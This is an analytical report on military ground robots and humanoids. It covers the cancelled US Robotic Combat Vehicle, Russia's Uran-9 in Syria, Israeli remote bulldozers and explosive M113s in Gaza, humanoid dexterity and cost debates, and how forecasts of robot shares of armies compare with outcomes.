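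By early March 2025, the US Army was preparing a contract for the winning Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV), Textron's Ripsaw 3. But around the same time, Army leaders put the RCV on a list of cuts that would move 8% of the budget to higher priorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*. In May, the general in charge of ground combat programmes told his staff that development would stop. An Army source said the service did not want to commit to one company "and pay almost $3 million per copy."

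Price and changing priorities therefore seem to have led the Army to cut the robot programme. The Army had known for months that the software was weak and had still been going ahead. The same round of cuts also stopped production of the M10 Booker, a new crewed light tank, so the cuts were not aimed only at robots. But poor autonomy probably made the price harder to justify, because each robot would have been an additional expensive vehicle that still needed an operator.

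The price also meant that the Army could not afford to lose these vehicles. If it lost one $3 million vehicle every ten missions (an invented rate), losses would average $300,000 per mission. In August 2025, the Army asked industry for a cheaper vehicle, the Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle, with a price limit of $650,000, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*. At that price and the same loss rate, losses would average $65,000 per mission.

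The Army also dropped its own driving software, as its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, confirmed in Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts*. He said the Army would instead look for the right company for each job, such as clearing obstacles, reconnaissance or strike. It had already hired three companies to supply off-road autonomy, and changed their contracts to let them use any vehicle. The Army scheduled their demonstrations for May 2026, according to its *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*.

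By November 2026, the trade publication Shephard was listing the RCV as cancelled (*A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options*), and several smaller programmes were under way. In July, the US Army picked four companies to build robots that can open a path through minefields and obstacles under fire (John 2026, *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability*). In August, it picked six more to build robots that carry supplies to infantry and bring back the wounded (John 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*). Army units will assess both kinds in early 2027, before any decision on production.

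*US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) also reports that a memo of 1 October ordered the Army to set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Almost eight years after the original plan, the Army is closer to having robots that carry supplies and clear mines than a robot that fights beside tanks.

### Uran-9 in Syria

Russia used a comparable machine, the Uran-9, in a real war. It is about the size of a small tank, carries a 30 mm cannon and machine guns, and was meant for reconnaissance and fire support, including in towns. An operator steers it by radio. The intended control range was up to 3 km, or 6 km with a team of the vehicles, according to Bendett (2018), *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*.

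In April 2018, Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian Defence Ministry institute, told a conference how the Uran-9 had performed in Syria. Among low-rise buildings, operators could control it from only 300 to 500 m away. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half.

The buildings must have blocked the signal, because the distances were far too short for the horizon to block it. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* points out that a control vehicle so close to the robot is likely to come under fire itself. That removes much of the benefit of having nobody aboard the robot.

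Besides the problems with the link, the Uran-9's rollers and suspension springs proved unreliable, and its cannon had six firing delays and one complete failure, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*. The vehicle also had to stop to fire because neither its weapons nor its sights were stabilised. It could identify targets no more than 2 km away, although its operator was meant to be able to send it further.

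These details all come from Anisimov's paper, but Anisimov was an official of the ministry that was testing the robot, and so had little reason to exaggerate its failures.

Anisimov concluded from the trial that uncrewed military systems would be unable to take part effectively in combat for the next 10 to 15 years. Until then, he recommended using each armed ground robot only once, against fixed defences, with repair crews nearby and other troops alongside. Ukraine's robots were attacking trenches within seven years, so his timing looks too pessimistic. His account of how armies would use such robots has held up better. The robots that blew up the dugout in July 2025 were single-use machines attacking a fixed position, and infantry were waiting down the road. The Droid's 45 days on guard fit that account less well, though the Droid still depended on a crew 4 km away.

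According to *From Hype to Humiliation*, an article by Kohanets for UNITED24 Media, Russia accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019 but has not sent it to Ukraine. Russian troops there use smaller robots such as the Kuryer. Since 2018, relay drones, satellite links and fibre-optic cables have allowed operators to work from much further away, and better engineering could fix the Uran-9's faulty springs and sights. The Syrian trial is therefore strong evidence against sending a heavy robot into a town on a single radio link, but weaker evidence against armed ground robots in general.

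### Israeli bulldozers and armoured vehicles in Gaza

Israel has used uncrewed vehicles heavily in a dense city, mostly to clear routes and demolish buildings. Its best-known vehicle is the Panda, a Caterpillar D9 armoured bulldozer with a remote-control kit from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). A month before the Gaza war began, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) presented it in *Innovation on the Modern Battlefield* (2023) as a way to remove bombs and traps in urban areas without risking soldiers. Ynet reports that it weighs about 50 tons and can dig, open routes and build earth banks.

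In Gaza, Pandas often drove at the head of a column and took most of the fire, including rockets and anti-tank missiles, according to CTech's *Robots of war*. A security official told CTech that commanders now sent them on tasks they would once have "thought ten times" about. The Defence Ministry ordered another 100 million shekels' (about $26 million) worth of conversion kits. The head of the Panda project, who works for the manufacturer, told Ynet in September 2026 that some vehicles had come back with the driver's compartment completely destroyed. If she is right, drivers in those vehicles would probably have died.

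Several things made the Panda's job in Gaza easier than the Uran-9's. A bulldozer works slowly and does not have to pick out targets. At 50 tons, it can push through rubble that would stop a small robot. The army already had mechanics and spare parts for the D9, and Israeli troops were usually close behind. Hamas also had nothing like Russia's jammers or FPV drone fleet, so the Panda's record does not show how long such a large, slow target would last near Pokrovsk.

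The Panda can now drive to a point, clear a route or build an earth bank of a given size by itself when an operator tells it to. But remotely operated vehicles of this kind still generally need one operator each, so moving the driver from the cab to a tablet makes the job much safer but doesn't save labour. IAI is still developing a system that would let one person supervise a group.

Israel also converted M113s, 1960s armoured personnel carriers whose armour is too weak for modern battlefields. At first, they mainly carried food and ammunition to troops deep inside Gaza. The army also packed some with explosives and detonated them beside buildings. This was standard procedure by June 2025, and by September officers reported that its use had tripled, according to The Jerusalem Post.

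Soldiers told an Israeli journalist that an M113 loaded with explosives had become a cheaper alternative to an air strike, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Reuters found that each vehicle carried 1 to 3 tonnes of explosives, and that these vehicles, air strikes and bulldozers levelled large parts of Gaza City before the ceasefire of 10 October (Reuters, in Malay Mail, 2026). One M113 destroyed a five-storey house in the suburb of Tel al-Hawa. Most residents, but not all, had fled after Israeli warnings.

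These vehicles destroy buildings so that soldiers do not have to search them, much as Ukrainian robots blow up shelters. This method is of little use to an army that wants to govern a working town.

Soldiers still have to go in to search buildings and tunnels without destroying them, though robots can make the first look safer. Israeli troops use small robots that can travel kilometres through tunnels, climb stairs and send back video. The IDF has discussed sending robots into tunnels and homes that may be booby-trapped before soldiers go in, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Robots being used to reduce risks to soldiers in combat*.

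Israeli and company statements sometimes suggest more than this. Lappin reports in *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system* that IAI said in 2024 its technology had enabled "fully robotic combat missions". The missions it listed were clearing paths, bridging gaps and dealing with improvised bombs. In November 2026, the Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva described a military robotics unit that can demolish buildings, kill fighters and scan enemy ground from kilometres away. Robots can take over this dangerous work from soldiers, but it does not amount to holding a neighbourhood or policing the people in it.

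### RUSI on transport, upkeep and operators

In 2023, the British military was trying out ground vehicles such as the autonomous Mission Master, which it ran on the Lulworth range. In a RUSI report that year, Hinton found that planners had often neglected how robots would reach the battlefield, what they could realistically do there and how soldiers would work with them.

Robots often cannot reach the battlefield under their own power. A robot with the range and charging time of the 33rd Brigade's supply robot, driving at 15 km/h, would take nearly three days to cover 200 km by road, including about 13 hours of driving and nine charging stops. An army on the move would have to carry its robots on trucks, which need drivers, fuel and space in the convoy. Hinton therefore wanted armies to plan transport, storage and battery charging in detail before buying robots in large numbers.

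Ukraine largely avoids this problem because its front moves slowly. The Khartiia crew's pickup towed its robot for only about an hour. Inside Unmanned Systems' *War of the Robots* argues that conditions like those of the First World War made cheap robots practical because the robots travel short distances along fairly predictable routes. An army that expected to advance 200 km could not simply copy Ukraine's system.

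Hinton also warned about the mental load on operators. A soldier steering a robot has to watch a screen, so somebody else may have to watch for the enemy. Hinton recommended new courses in maintenance and repair, close ties with manufacturers, and lessons about robots in basic training. He also wanted trials on busy firing ranges, so that as many soldiers as possible would get used to the machines. Ukraine's shortage of experienced instructors suggests he was right to want training to start early.

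### Do peacetime armies lack the technology or the need?

US spending on uncrewed systems offers some support for blaming the technology. Ground vehicles consistently received less than 5% of that spending over a decade, and Alexander attributes this to the difficulty of moving over land autonomously.

Ukraine and Israel used uncrewed ground vehicles without waiting for autonomy, with people controlling nearly every one. The US Army could have bought remotely driven supply robots years ago if it had been willing to accept their limits.

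The Pentagon has usually asked more of its ground robots than Ukraine has. Many American models are more complicated than the ones Ukraine buys and expects to lose (Croxton, 2026, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*). For a demonstration planned for October 2026 in North Dakota, the Pentagon wanted robots that could avoid obstacles by themselves, cross all kinds of terrain and connect to military networks (Harper, 2026, *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*). Even the RCV's cheaper successor could cost as much as 28 Ukrainian supply robots at $23,000 each, though it would be a much larger vehicle.

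These demands are reasonable for an army that, unlike Ukraine's, has time to wait and does not know where it will fight next or which routes it will use.

Israel provides the best evidence that need matters, because the same army used robots before and during a major war. In April 2025, an Israeli military official said the army had used robotic tools for over a decade "but in very small numbers", and was now using them in large-scale warfare (Eglash 2025, *Israel's unmanned bulldozers breaking ground in Gaza war*). The Panda was ready before the war, so the sudden growth in use came mainly from demand. But IAI and others had spent more than 15 years developing robotic ground vehicles, and without that work the army would have had much less to order.

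Ukraine's spending also suggests that need affects how much a country spends on ground robots. Ukraine is producing more than 7 million aerial drones this year and aims to produce only 50,000 ground robots, according to Washington Monthly (2026). That is about 140 drones for every robot, but each robot costs much more. If an aerial drone costs $1,000 on average, which is only a guess, Ukraine would spend about six times as much on aerial drones as on ground robots. The Pentagon requested about 45 times as much for aerial drones as for ground robots in fiscal year 2026.

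However, urgent need does not make a robot work. Russia has been desperate for ways to spare its troops in Ukraine but still has not sent the Uran-9 there. For supply, mine clearing and demolition, peacetime armies seem to lag mainly because they can wait, and one that suddenly needed such robots might have thousands within two or three years, as Ukraine did. It could not buy a robot that clears a house and then holds it, because neither Ukraine nor Israel has shown that it has one.

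## Legged and humanoid robots as soldiers

To clear the village's houses without wrecking them, a machine would have to climb stairs, open doors and lift cellar hatches. These are all designed for people, as are the trucks, radios and rifles armies already own. A humanoid, a robot with two arms, usually two legs and roughly human proportions, could in principle use them all without modification. Robot Today's *FUTURE WARFARE*, a survey of military ground robots, lists stairwells, rubble and narrow corridors as places where wheeled and tracked machines fail.

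A robot with legs could get down into a cellar, and if it also had hands, it could clear a jammed gun, change a battery or search a prisoner. Ukraine has armed robots, but soldiers still do those last three jobs. Robot dogs can climb stairs but usually have no hands.

### Learning to walk and to handle objects

Developers now commonly teach robots to walk by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* (Sexton, 2025) describes how they speed this up by training a virtual copy of the robot in a physics simulation. The score might increase with distance covered and decrease with energy used, and the attempt ends if the robot falls. Thousands of copies can practise at once without breaking anything. Engineers then load the trained software onto the real robot. No simulation is exact, so they usually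 vary the friction, body weight and motor strength during training. Software that can handle all those variations has a good chance of working on a real floor.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that humanoid companies seem to have added this learning to a balancing method from about 1970. The method keeps the centre of pressure under the feet within the area they cover. In the simplest model, the centre of pressure is at x − (h/g) × a, where x is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, h its height, a its forward acceleration and g gravitational acceleration. If a robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m up brakes at 2 m/s², the centre of pressure moves about 18 cm ahead of the centre of mass. That is beyond the toes of a 25 cm foot placed directly underneath, so the robot has to take another step or fall.

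Robots mostly learn to handle objects by imitating people. An operator steers the robot through a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times, and engineers train a neural network to copy the recordings. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who estimates that this gives a precision of 1 to 3 cm, with little finger control beyond opening and closing the hand. That is enough to fold a towel. In 2025, the humanoid makers Tesla and Figure were moving to videos of people doing chores, a cheaper source of examples.

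Walking has advanced faster than handling objects, partly because it is easier to simulate. A foot pressing on firm ground is much simpler to model than a cloth, a cable or a cartridge belt, and a program can easily detect whether the robot fell. Timothy B. Lee similarly argued in Asterisk that dancing is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force.

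Handling objects also involves many steps that can each go wrong. If changing a battery takes ten steps and a robot succeeds at each 95% of the time (an invented figure), it completes the job about 60% of the time. A robot that stumbles while walking can often recover with its next footstep, but a robot that drops a screw into the mud may not be able to continue.

### Production, price and endurance in late 2026

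Humanoid robot production is growing very fast, though nobody knows exactly how many robots companies ship. The table lists shipment counts for the first half of 2026 from *IDC* (Gasgoo, 2026), *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Coverage |
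|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | World |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | World |
| A Chinese industry alliance | over 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| A Chinese industry committee | over 40,000 | China |

Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since some robots sold as humanoids have wheels instead of legs. IDC's count is more than five times its figure for a year earlier. The largest maker, China's AgiBot, had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). By most of these counts, the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in half a year was about the same as the number of ground robots Ukraine had contracted by July.

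Many of these humanoids are not yet doing much useful work. The Chinese committee's report says the industry has moved past small trials into routine use. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), which covers the same shipment figure, describes manufacturers using robots on trial factory lines.

Humanoid robot prices vary more than tenfold. Robot Today lists a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree at about $16,000 and the Phantom MK-1, an American model intended for military use, at about $150,000. One leading developer told The Robot Report that each of its robots costs several hundred thousand dollars. The same article says the cheaper Chinese models can do less.

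Humanoid makers rarely publish how long their robots run between failures. Lee imagines a prototype that runs for an hour or two per charge and needs repair after a few days, and contrasts it with a human body, which can work for decades. A robot that failed once every 100 hours on average would break down about seven times during a month of continuous guard duty.

Batteries would limit a humanoid soldier even if it never broke down. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts the power use of Tesla's Optimus humanoid at about 0.3 kW. Running at that rate for a day takes 7.2 kWh, or about 36 kg of lithium-ion batteries at a typical 0.2 kWh per kilogram. A humanoid may use less power when standing still, but a parked tracked vehicle needs none to stay upright.

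The Phantom MK-1 is 1.8 m tall, weighs 80 kg and walks at about 6 km/h, according to the Chinese trade site RFID World. At that speed, a supply trip of 10 km each way would take 3 hours 20 minutes. A typical ground robot in Ukraine could do it in 1 hour 20 minutes at its top speed of 15 km/h.

It is also unclear how well humanoids handle unfamiliar objects. Makers publish many videos of robots doing one task, but Brooks wrote in 2025 that the skills in such videos transfer poorly to other tasks. Holson has proposed fifteen tests that any eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. An army would learn more from tests like these than from a dance routine, because soldiers constantly handle objects that nobody has laid out in advance.

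### Military service, trials and demonstrations

The US Marine Corps tried the LS3, a four-legged pack carrier made by Boston Dynamics, and gave it up in 2015, largely because its engine was too loud. Modern robot dogs are battery-powered and much quieter, and some are already in military service.

The US Air Force uses Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 to patrol the perimeters of its bases, and the Marines use it for reconnaissance, according to Robot Today. It can walk for three hours or stay on standby for 21. Its maker has also demonstrated it with a rifle, but a person has to steer the robot and fire the weapon. Patrolling a friendly base is much easier than holding a position under attack, so these patrols are weak evidence of how well the robot would perform at the front.

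In May 2024, Chinese state television showed Unitree B1 robot dogs taking part in a simulated urban assault during an exercise with Cambodia. A Chinese soldier told the broadcaster that such robots could replace people in reconnaissance and strikes. Unitree has pledged not to weaponise its robots, but it may not be able to control what buyers do with them.

Robot Today describes $3,000 robot dogs in Chinese military exercises. That is the price of Unitree's small GO2 Pro, while the B1 is a larger industrial machine. An army could afford to lose far more GO2 Pros than Vision 60s, which cost about $150,000 each.

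The main evidence on humanoids in war comes from two Phantom MK-1 robots that the American start-up Foundation Future Industries sent to Ukraine in February 2026. *U.S. Army Selects Five Winners in Humanoid Robot Competition* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that they mainly carried supplies in dangerous areas. *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) cites reports that they did reconnaissance at the front. A trial of two robots cannot show whether humanoids would work as regular equipment, as Ukraine's wheeled and tracked robots already do.

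Militarnyi reports that in the trial the robot carried only about 20 kg, had a short battery life and poor waterproofing, and tended to break down and lose its balance. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) adds that field robots need stronger joints and the ability to stand up after a fall.

Foundation says that its successor, the Phantom MK2, can carry 91 kg, keeps out rain and dust, and can learn some operations from as few as 60 demonstrations. The MK2 has not been through a comparable trial. Foundation plans to begin early production in 2027, but it failed to pay its staff on time in October and has dismissed a co-founder, according to *Foundation Future Industries, stipendi saltati e CEO sotto accusa* (Violante, 2026).

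Ukraine is nevertheless interested in having its own humanoids. In July 2026, Brave1 opened a contest to fund Ukrainian projects that could reduce the risks soldiers take, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania lanza un programa para desarrollar robots humanoides* (2026). Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants a humanoid to kill a Russian soldier within six months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'*. Meeting that goal would show that a humanoid can use a weapon, but one remotely controlled shot would be little evidence of how useful it would be as infantry.

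The US Army is still working on the components of humanoid robots. Its xTechHumanoid contest drew 103 entries, and nine finalists demonstrated their technology at a Marine base in September 2026. Of the five winners, only the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition entered a nearly complete humanoid, called Alex, which has some armour and combines autonomy with operator control. Two others won for power supplies, one for touch sensors in robot fingers, and one for software that translates an operator's commands into movements. The Phantom's short battery life shows the need for better power supplies, and critics consider hands the weakest part of humanoids.

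### The dispute over touch

Brooks thinks companies are training humanoids' hands on the wrong data. His companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the PackBot robot, which armies have used for bomb disposal. He now sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but he also has decades of experience with robot arms.

Brooks argues that machine learning's successes in speech, images and language each depended on engineers first putting the data into a suitable form. Speech software, for example, typically cuts sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each into frequency bands. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of the signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. If videos of hands leave out the information that guides the fingers, he argues, more videos will not supply it.

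He also writes that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. They can detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long.

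Brooks also doubts the usual learning method, which directly links what the robot currently senses to its next movement. He thinks people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He therefore expects it to take more than ten years before anyone profitably uses humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

One reply is that robots do not have to sense the world as people do. Self-driving cars make up for the limits of their cameras with lidar and radar, and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared. Brooks accepted this when a reader suggested other sensors, since his objection was to learning from ordinary video alone. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are already collecting richer data by having a person wear a glove attached to a robot hand with touch sensors. The person moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the resistance at the joints.

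Another reader suggested that robots might learn to use their hands from enough video, just as language models became fluent from text without experiencing the things that words describe. But the reader noted that nobody has as much data on handling objects as there is text on the internet. If software is the main bottleneck, as Ajeya Cotra suspects in her debate with Lee on self-sufficient AI, better AI could also make existing robot hands more useful.

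Robots with poor hands may also be good enough for many jobs. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks if people put bigger knobs on machines. The match experiment partly supports this, because the woman still lit the match with numb fingertips. She was slower, but a robot reloading a gun in a shelter may have half a minute to spare. However, she could still feel with the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice.

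Brooks's argument therefore matters more for some military jobs than for others. Carrying a crate, dragging a stretcher or pulling a trigger requires little sense of touch. An army could also redesign its ammunition boxes and battery latches for clumsy hands, as Lee suggests for machines generally, but it could not redesign the cellar doors in enemy buildings. Searching a prisoner is harder still. Checking a coat for a grenade is much like Brooks's example of a skill that requires touch, which is reaching into a bag's inner pocket and recognising the objects by feel.

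### How cheap humanoids could become

Todd argues that mass production could make humanoid robots very cheap. When he wrote, they cost about $100,000 each and companies made perhaps 10,000 a year. He assumes that the price falls by 20% each time production doubles, as it did for solar panels. A thousandfold increase in production, or about ten doublings, would bring the price down to roughly $10,000.

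He thinks the price could eventually fall to about $2,000, because a humanoid contains only a tenth of the material in a car. His estimate allows for the difficulty of making parts for fine movement.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 20%. Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. At 10%, the same growth in production would lower the price only to about $35,000. But his $10,000 estimate is not absurdly low for the amount of material involved. For an 80 kg robot, that is $125 per kilogram, almost 19 times the price per kilogram of a 1,500 kg car that also costs $10,000.

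Brooks expects a much smaller fall in price, and thinks robots might become four times cheaper at most (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). He says that machines lifting real loads cannot keep shrinking as computer chips did. His argument is a good reason not to expect prices to fall as they did for computing, but it does not rule out Todd's estimate, which relies on making more robots rather than smaller ones.

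Todd also estimates how quickly production could grow if car factories switched to making robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing around 135 billion kg in total. If factories converted half that capacity to 80 kg robots, they could make nearly a billion a year, perhaps within five years. One reader objected that cars are simple by comparison, and that precise joints, calibration and the supply of parts would slow the process, which he or she guessed would take 20 years. Todd agrees that scaling up would probably take much longer without the car factories, and that some part, such as a sensor, could become a bottleneck.

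An army would need far fewer than a billion robots. Judging by IDC's count, production is now about 50,000 a year and would have to double between four and five times to reach a million. If it doubled annually, that would take less than five years. Todd also assumes that the robots are good enough to replace people, which is a harder condition to meet, because few customers will buy robots in such numbers if they often fall over.

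His estimates of running costs apply even less well to war. A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about 40 cents an hour, or less than a dollar with maintenance and electricity. He expects the additional cost of running the AI, initially perhaps $10 an hour, to become negligible within six years. If the enemy destroys the robot after 20 hours, the hardware alone has cost $500 an hour.

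### Humanoids and tracked vehicles under fire

A humanoid has several disadvantages in the open. It is as tall as a soldier, and a damaged knee may make it fall, whereas the Ukrainian evacuation robot that hit a mine kept going on a damaged wheel. RFID World reports that the Phantom's heat signature resembles a person's, which could make the enemy mistake it for one. Drones in the kill zone target people, so the resemblance would mainly help an army that wanted a decoy.

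Falls can also injure friendly troops. Brooks points out that doubling a robot's size in every direction makes it eight times as heavy and gives its centre of mass twice as far to fall, so toppling releases 16 times as much energy. He advises people to stay at least 3 m from a full-size walking robot, because its powerful legs can lash out as it falls. Soldiers cannot keep that distance in a trench, on a staircase, or when they are wounded and the robot is carrying them.

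For supply runs, we can compare the machines by cost per kilogram delivered. According to Robot Today, a typical Ukrainian supply robot costs $15,800 to $18,400 and survives seven or eight trips carrying 150 to 200 kg, at $2,000 to $2,300 a trip. That is at most about $15 per kilogram, using the highest cost per trip and the smallest load. A humanoid with price P and load L must survive P / (15 × L) trips to match that cost. The MK2's price is unknown, so its three rows show possible prices.

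| Robot | Price | Load | Trips needed to match a tracked robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom MK-1 | $150,000 | 20 kg | 500 |
| MK2, at half the MK-1's price | $75,000 | 91 kg | 55 |
| MK2, at a quarter of the price (Brooks's limit) | $37,500 | 91 kg | 27 |
| MK2, at Todd's estimate for mass production | $10,000 | 91 kg | 7 |

The MK-1 has no realistic chance of surviving 500 trips near the front. A humanoid would be competitive with tracked robots if it carried the MK2's claimed load, cost as little as Todd expects, and survived about as often as they do. But mass production would make tracked robots cheaper too, and they have fewer joints to make. In *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, Amir (2026) also argues that battlefield conditions favour much simpler machines.

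The comparison changes indoors, where a tracked robot that cannot climb the stairs is useless whatever its price. A humanoid could be worth $150,000 if it searched a house where a soldier would otherwise have died. No army has shown that a humanoid can do this against armed defenders, and robot dogs may be able to do it first. They have four legs to balance on and can lie down to save power. In December 2025, Ghost Robotics introduced a six-jointed arm with force sensing for its Vision 60 robot dog, so a robot does not need a human shape to try a door handle.

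Armies may be able to use humanoids sooner behind the front than on it, because a fall there does less harm. In a shelter like the one where the Droid's crew serviced it, soldiers could lay out batteries and ammunition in the same place every time, which suits a robot that learns by imitation. Using humanoids for this work could reduce the support staff that uncrewed vehicles need. But the humanoids would need technicians too, so an army would save labour only if they did more maintenance work than they created.

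## Military forecasts of how many soldiers robots will replace

In 2000, the US Congress set a goal that a third of the Army's future ground combat vehicles would be unmanned by 2015. Generals and ministers in several countries have since given their own figures for the share of an army that robots will make up, mostly between a quarter and a third. The table lists the main forecasts and targets relevant to ground forces, and their status in early December 2026.

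| Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | 2000 | "one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned" | 2015 | Missed |
| General Robert Cone, US Army | January 2014 | A brigade might shrink from about 4,000 soldiers to 3,000, with robots making up the loss | None | No US brigade has done this |
| S. Popov, in the Russian army's journal | 2017 | Robots should reach 30% of the army's weapons and equipment | 2025 | Missed for ground robots |
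| General Mark Carleton-Smith, British Army | Autumn 2020 | Teams of people and machines should be commonplace | 2025 | Probably missed |
| General Nick Carter, head of the British armed forces | November 2020 | "an army of 120,000, of which 30,000 might be robots, who knows?" | 2030s | Open |
| General Mark Milley, retired head of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff | July 2024 | "25% to a third of the U.S. military will be robotic" | 2034 to 2039 | Open |
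| Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister | April 2026 | "100% of frontline logistics should be performed by robotic systems" | None | About 80% in one corps, by one commander's estimate |
| Fedorov | April 2026 | The ministry will contract 25,000 UGVs | Mid-2026 | Nearly met, with over 22,000 by July |
| Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps | May 2026 | Ground robots will replace about 30% of its infantry | End of 2026 | Unclear |
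| Fedorov, out of office | September 2026 | Ukraine will take a Russian position without infantry | September 2027 | Open |

### The original wording

Congress's goal covered only vehicles that the Army bought through Future Combat Systems, the programme it cancelled in 2009, so the tanks the Army already owned did not count. A remotely controlled vehicle qualified as unmanned as long as soldiers could recover and reuse it. That condition would exclude the robots that Ukraine drives into bunkers and blows up.

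Cone was describing an idea for the Army to study. *Shrinking Army Studies Buying Robots to Replace Soldiers* (2014) reports that he had "clear guidance to think about" robots doing some of a brigade's tasks, but gives no date beyond "coming years". Popular Science soon added a date in its headline, *Robots May Replace One-Fourth Of U.S. Combat Soldiers By 2030, Says General*, although the article's opening refers to the middle of the century.

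Carter's remark also came to sound more certain as people repeated it. The Independent's *Thousands of ‘robot soldiers’ could be fighting in British army* includes his "who knows?", and Engadget's *UK general says a quarter of the army could be robots* notes that he was not setting a firm target. In his next sentence, quoted in Gizmodo's *UK defense chief says army could have 30,000 robots*, he suggested judging an army by its effect instead of its numbers. Three years later, Hinton gave the forecast as 90,000 soldiers and 30,000 robots. He subtracted correctly but left out Carter's doubt. Carter also left open whether the robots would replace soldiers or join them.

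Milley became slightly more cautious. The US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing quotes an earlier speech in which he expected "at least" a third of the world's advanced militaries to be robotic within 10 to 15 years. By 2024, he called the forecast "my guess" and had lowered the bottom of the range to 25%, according to Army Times' *One third of US military could be robotic by 2039* (2024). Both versions cover all the services, so aircraft and ships count towards the third. Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* (2024) reports that he did expect fewer troops as a result.

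The Russian figure exists in at least two versions. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021) cites Popov's article, where the figure refers to the army's "weaponry and hardware structure". A blog post, *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (The Dragon's Tales, 2016), gives the goal as 30% of "combat power". Outsiders cannot easily check which version is official. The analyst Samuel Bendett told CNAS (2020), an American think tank, that the Defence Ministry's programme for military robotics up to 2025 is classified.

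Ukraine's 30% figure has even more versions. An adviser to General Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, said the corps planned to replace roughly 30% of its infantry by the end of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *From drones augmenting infantry to drones replacing it*. According to the Lowy Institute, Biletskyi himself argued only that units actively using robots could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by then, and perhaps up to 80% fewer in the future. His deputy, Maksym Zhorin, told 24 Канал in June that the corps would replace 30% by autumn. The Insider describes a plan for Ukraine's forces as a whole to replace up to 30% of personnel in the hardest sectors. Even a 5% reduction would meet a target of "up to 30%".

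### Shares of vehicles, missions and posts

These percentages measure different things, so the same unit can score very differently on each. In an invented example, a company has 120 soldiers, 12 crewed vehicles and eight heavy machine guns. It buys four supply robots and two robots that each carry another heavy machine gun. The six robots do work that used to take 21 soldiers, but if each needs three soldiers to manage it, as Hinton reports from some experiments, together they need 18. The supply robots make 80 of the company's 100 monthly supply runs.

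| Measure | Calculation | Robots' share | Who used a similar measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply runs | 80 of 100 | 80% | Fedorov |
| Vehicles | 6 of 18 | 33% | Congress |
| Combat power, counted crudely in heavy machine guns | 2 of 10 | 20% | The second Russian version |
| Robots among soldiers and robots together | 6 of 123 | 5% | Carter |
| Soldiers' posts saved | 3 of 120 | 2.5% | Cone |

The company would meet Congress's goal and come fairly close to Fedorov's, having saved three soldiers.

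The company could not cut its number of soldiers by 30% just by buying more of the same robots. Each robot does the work of 3.5 soldiers but needs three soldiers itself, so even if robots did all the work, the company would need only 14% fewer soldiers. If better software and sturdier machines reduced the crew to one soldier per robot, 15 robots would be enough for a 30% cut.

A corps that counts only front-line infantry can report a much larger reduction. If the 18 people who manage the robots work from cellars several kilometres back, the company has 21 fewer soldiers at the front, a drop of 17.5%, but still has almost as many people to feed.

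Public statements also tend to count each trip as a separate soldier. The Lowy Institute equates the 200 tonnes that one brigade's robots moved in a month with 10,000 soldiers carrying 20 kg each. About 333 soldiers making one such trip a day could have moved the same load in that month. Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026) reports that 22,000 uncrewed missions in three months spared "that many soldiers" from the most dangerous work, though many soldiers would have gone on more than one of those missions.

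### The record so far

The American and Russian targets for robot shares have both expired, and neither country came close on the ground.

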